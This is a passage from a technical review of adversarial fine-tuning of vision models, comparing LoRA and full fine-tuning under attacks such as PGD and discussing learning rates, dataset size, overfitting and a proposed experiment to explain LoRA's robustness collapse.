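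| UCF101 (human actions) | 1.14 (1.14) | 37.75 (71.85) |

On the pets and actions datasets, LoRA trained with fixed-strength attacks collapsed, but DAC-LoRA did not. The same happened with the version of CLIP that uses larger patches. CLIP's own weights were frozen in all of these runs, so they cannot have caused the collapse.

Umrajkar's evaluation was fairly weak because it used 20-step PGD without AutoAttack. The set-up description gives the test budget as 8/255, but a later table lists the same figures under 2/255 and gives lower ones for 8/255, such as 27.45% on the pets dataset. The figures above were therefore probably measured at 2/255, a quarter of the usual larger budget.

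The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the curriculum. DAC-LoRA adds a loss term that keeps the features of clean and attacked images similar, and this might prevent a collapse by itself. The paper does not state the training budget of the fixed-strength runs either, and a budget above DAC-LoRA's 2/255 could have contributed to their failure. The results show that a change in training can prevent LoRA from collapsing on a standard backbone, but not which change is responsible or how close the result comes to full fine-tuning.

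### Optimisers and learning rates

Studies of lightweight adaptation also use very different training settings, which can affect their scores for what is nominally the same method. The table lists the settings used in three of the main comparisons.

| Setting | Hua and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD | SGD |
| Learning rate, LoRA | Best of four, 0.001 to 0.05 | 5 | 0.04 |
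| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | Best of four, 0.0001 to 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Epochs on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

An SGD learning rate of 5 is less extreme than it looks, because SGD and AdamW rates cannot be compared directly. SGD multiplies the learning rate by the gradient, so a gradient of 0.0001 moves a weight by 0.0005. AdamW first divides the gradient by its typical size, so a rate of 0.01 would move the same weight by roughly 0.01, or 20 times as far.

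Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are easier to compare under the same optimiser, but with SGD, a rate that suits full fine-tuning may hardly change LoRA's weights. LoRA's correction is BA, and B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is exactly zero at the first step. The gradient for B is multiplied by A, whose entries are usually small. This is another reason to doubt the LoRA baseline of Wang and colleagues.

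Searching for the learning rate is safer, but the right range can be hard to guess. For robust backbones, Hua and colleagues list best LoRA rates that differ by a factor of 50 between datasets. On CIFAR-100 the best rate was the highest they tried, and on Caltech256 it was the lowest, so better rates may lie outside the range they searched. When they started from an adversarially trained classifier instead of a random one and widened the search, the best rate on Caltech256 was 0.0001, a tenth of the previous minimum.

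The final classifier's initialization also affects robust accuracy, because a random classifier initially sends uninformative gradients into the pretrained layers. Hua and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning for a robust Swin-B on Caltech256 from 49.13% to 52.85% just by training the classifier on clean images first. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* addresses the same problem by giving the classifier and backbone separate learning rates. Nobody seems to have tested whether either method prevents LoRA's collapse on a standard backbone.

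### Small datasets and overfitting

LoRA also had much more training data on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded, than on Caltech256, where it collapsed (about 50,000 images against 14,649). The number of images alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the LoRA of Yuan and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 60% on Imagenette, which has about 13,000 training images. But Imagenette has only ten classes and Caltech256 has 257, so the number of images per class could still matter.

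A smaller dataset also means less training. A 20-epoch run on CIFAR-10 processes a million images, counting repeats, while a 40-epoch run on Caltech256 processes about 586,000 and has nearly 26 times as many classes to learn. If the model is slow to start learning the task, the smaller run has less time to recover. More training on the same images would address this problem, but overfitting could only be addressed with more data.

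The DAC-LoRA experiments show how easily a training failure can be mistaken for a limit of the features. Going from 4 to 16 images per class raised robust accuracy at 2/255 in all eight combinations of network and dataset, but lowered it at 8/255 in seven of them. In principle, extra data should not make robustness harder to learn. Every run lasted 500 iterations, so with 16 images per class each image appeared only a quarter as often, and the harder 8/255 task may have needed longer training.

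Overfitting is a poor explanation for LoRA's collapse, although it does occur in lightweight adversarial training. Hua and colleagues kept the epoch with the best validation result, so if LoRA had learned the task and then overfitted, the epoch they kept should have been an earlier, better one. Ngnawé and colleagues found negligible overfitting of robust accuracy in the schedule experiments. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) does report that adversarial prompt tuning makes CLIP more robust on the classes it was trained on but generalises poorly.

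### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would apply the same improvements to full and lightweight fine-tuning. It could start from one standard ViT-B and compare full fine-tuning, LoRA in every block, adapters, deep prompts and linear probing, each with a fixed budget and with several schedules. Each combination would need its own learning-rate search, with every trial run to the end so that a slow start does not rule it out. The experiment could use Caltech256, all of CIFAR-10 and a random 14,649 CIFAR-10 images to separate the effects of dataset size and task. It should repeat each run with several random seeds and measure robust accuracy under AutoAttack on training and test images.

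If robust accuracy were high on the training images but not on the test images, the failure would be one of generalisation. Otherwise, the main evidence would be how close better training brings LoRA to full fine-tuning.

Suppose scheduled full fine-tuning reaches 45% on test images, while LoRA reaches 5% with a fixed budget and 40% with a schedule. The frozen weights could then explain at most 5 points of LoRA's original 40-point gap from full fine-tuning. If LoRA stayed at 5% with the schedule, a cap would be more plausible, but a better training setting might still exist.

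Starting LoRA from a different point would test this more directly. One could adversarially fine-tune every weight, subtract the pretrained weights, and use the 16 strongest directions of the change in each matrix as LoRA's initial correction. All the other backbone weights would return to their pretrained values, and LoRA training would continue from there with the robust network's classifier. If the result were far more robust than LoRA from its usual start, a good setting must have existed that the usual training missed. If not, the test could be repeated at ranks 64 and 256. A sharp improvement at some rank would suggest that the limit comes from the rank of the update, since the frozen weights would be the same each time.
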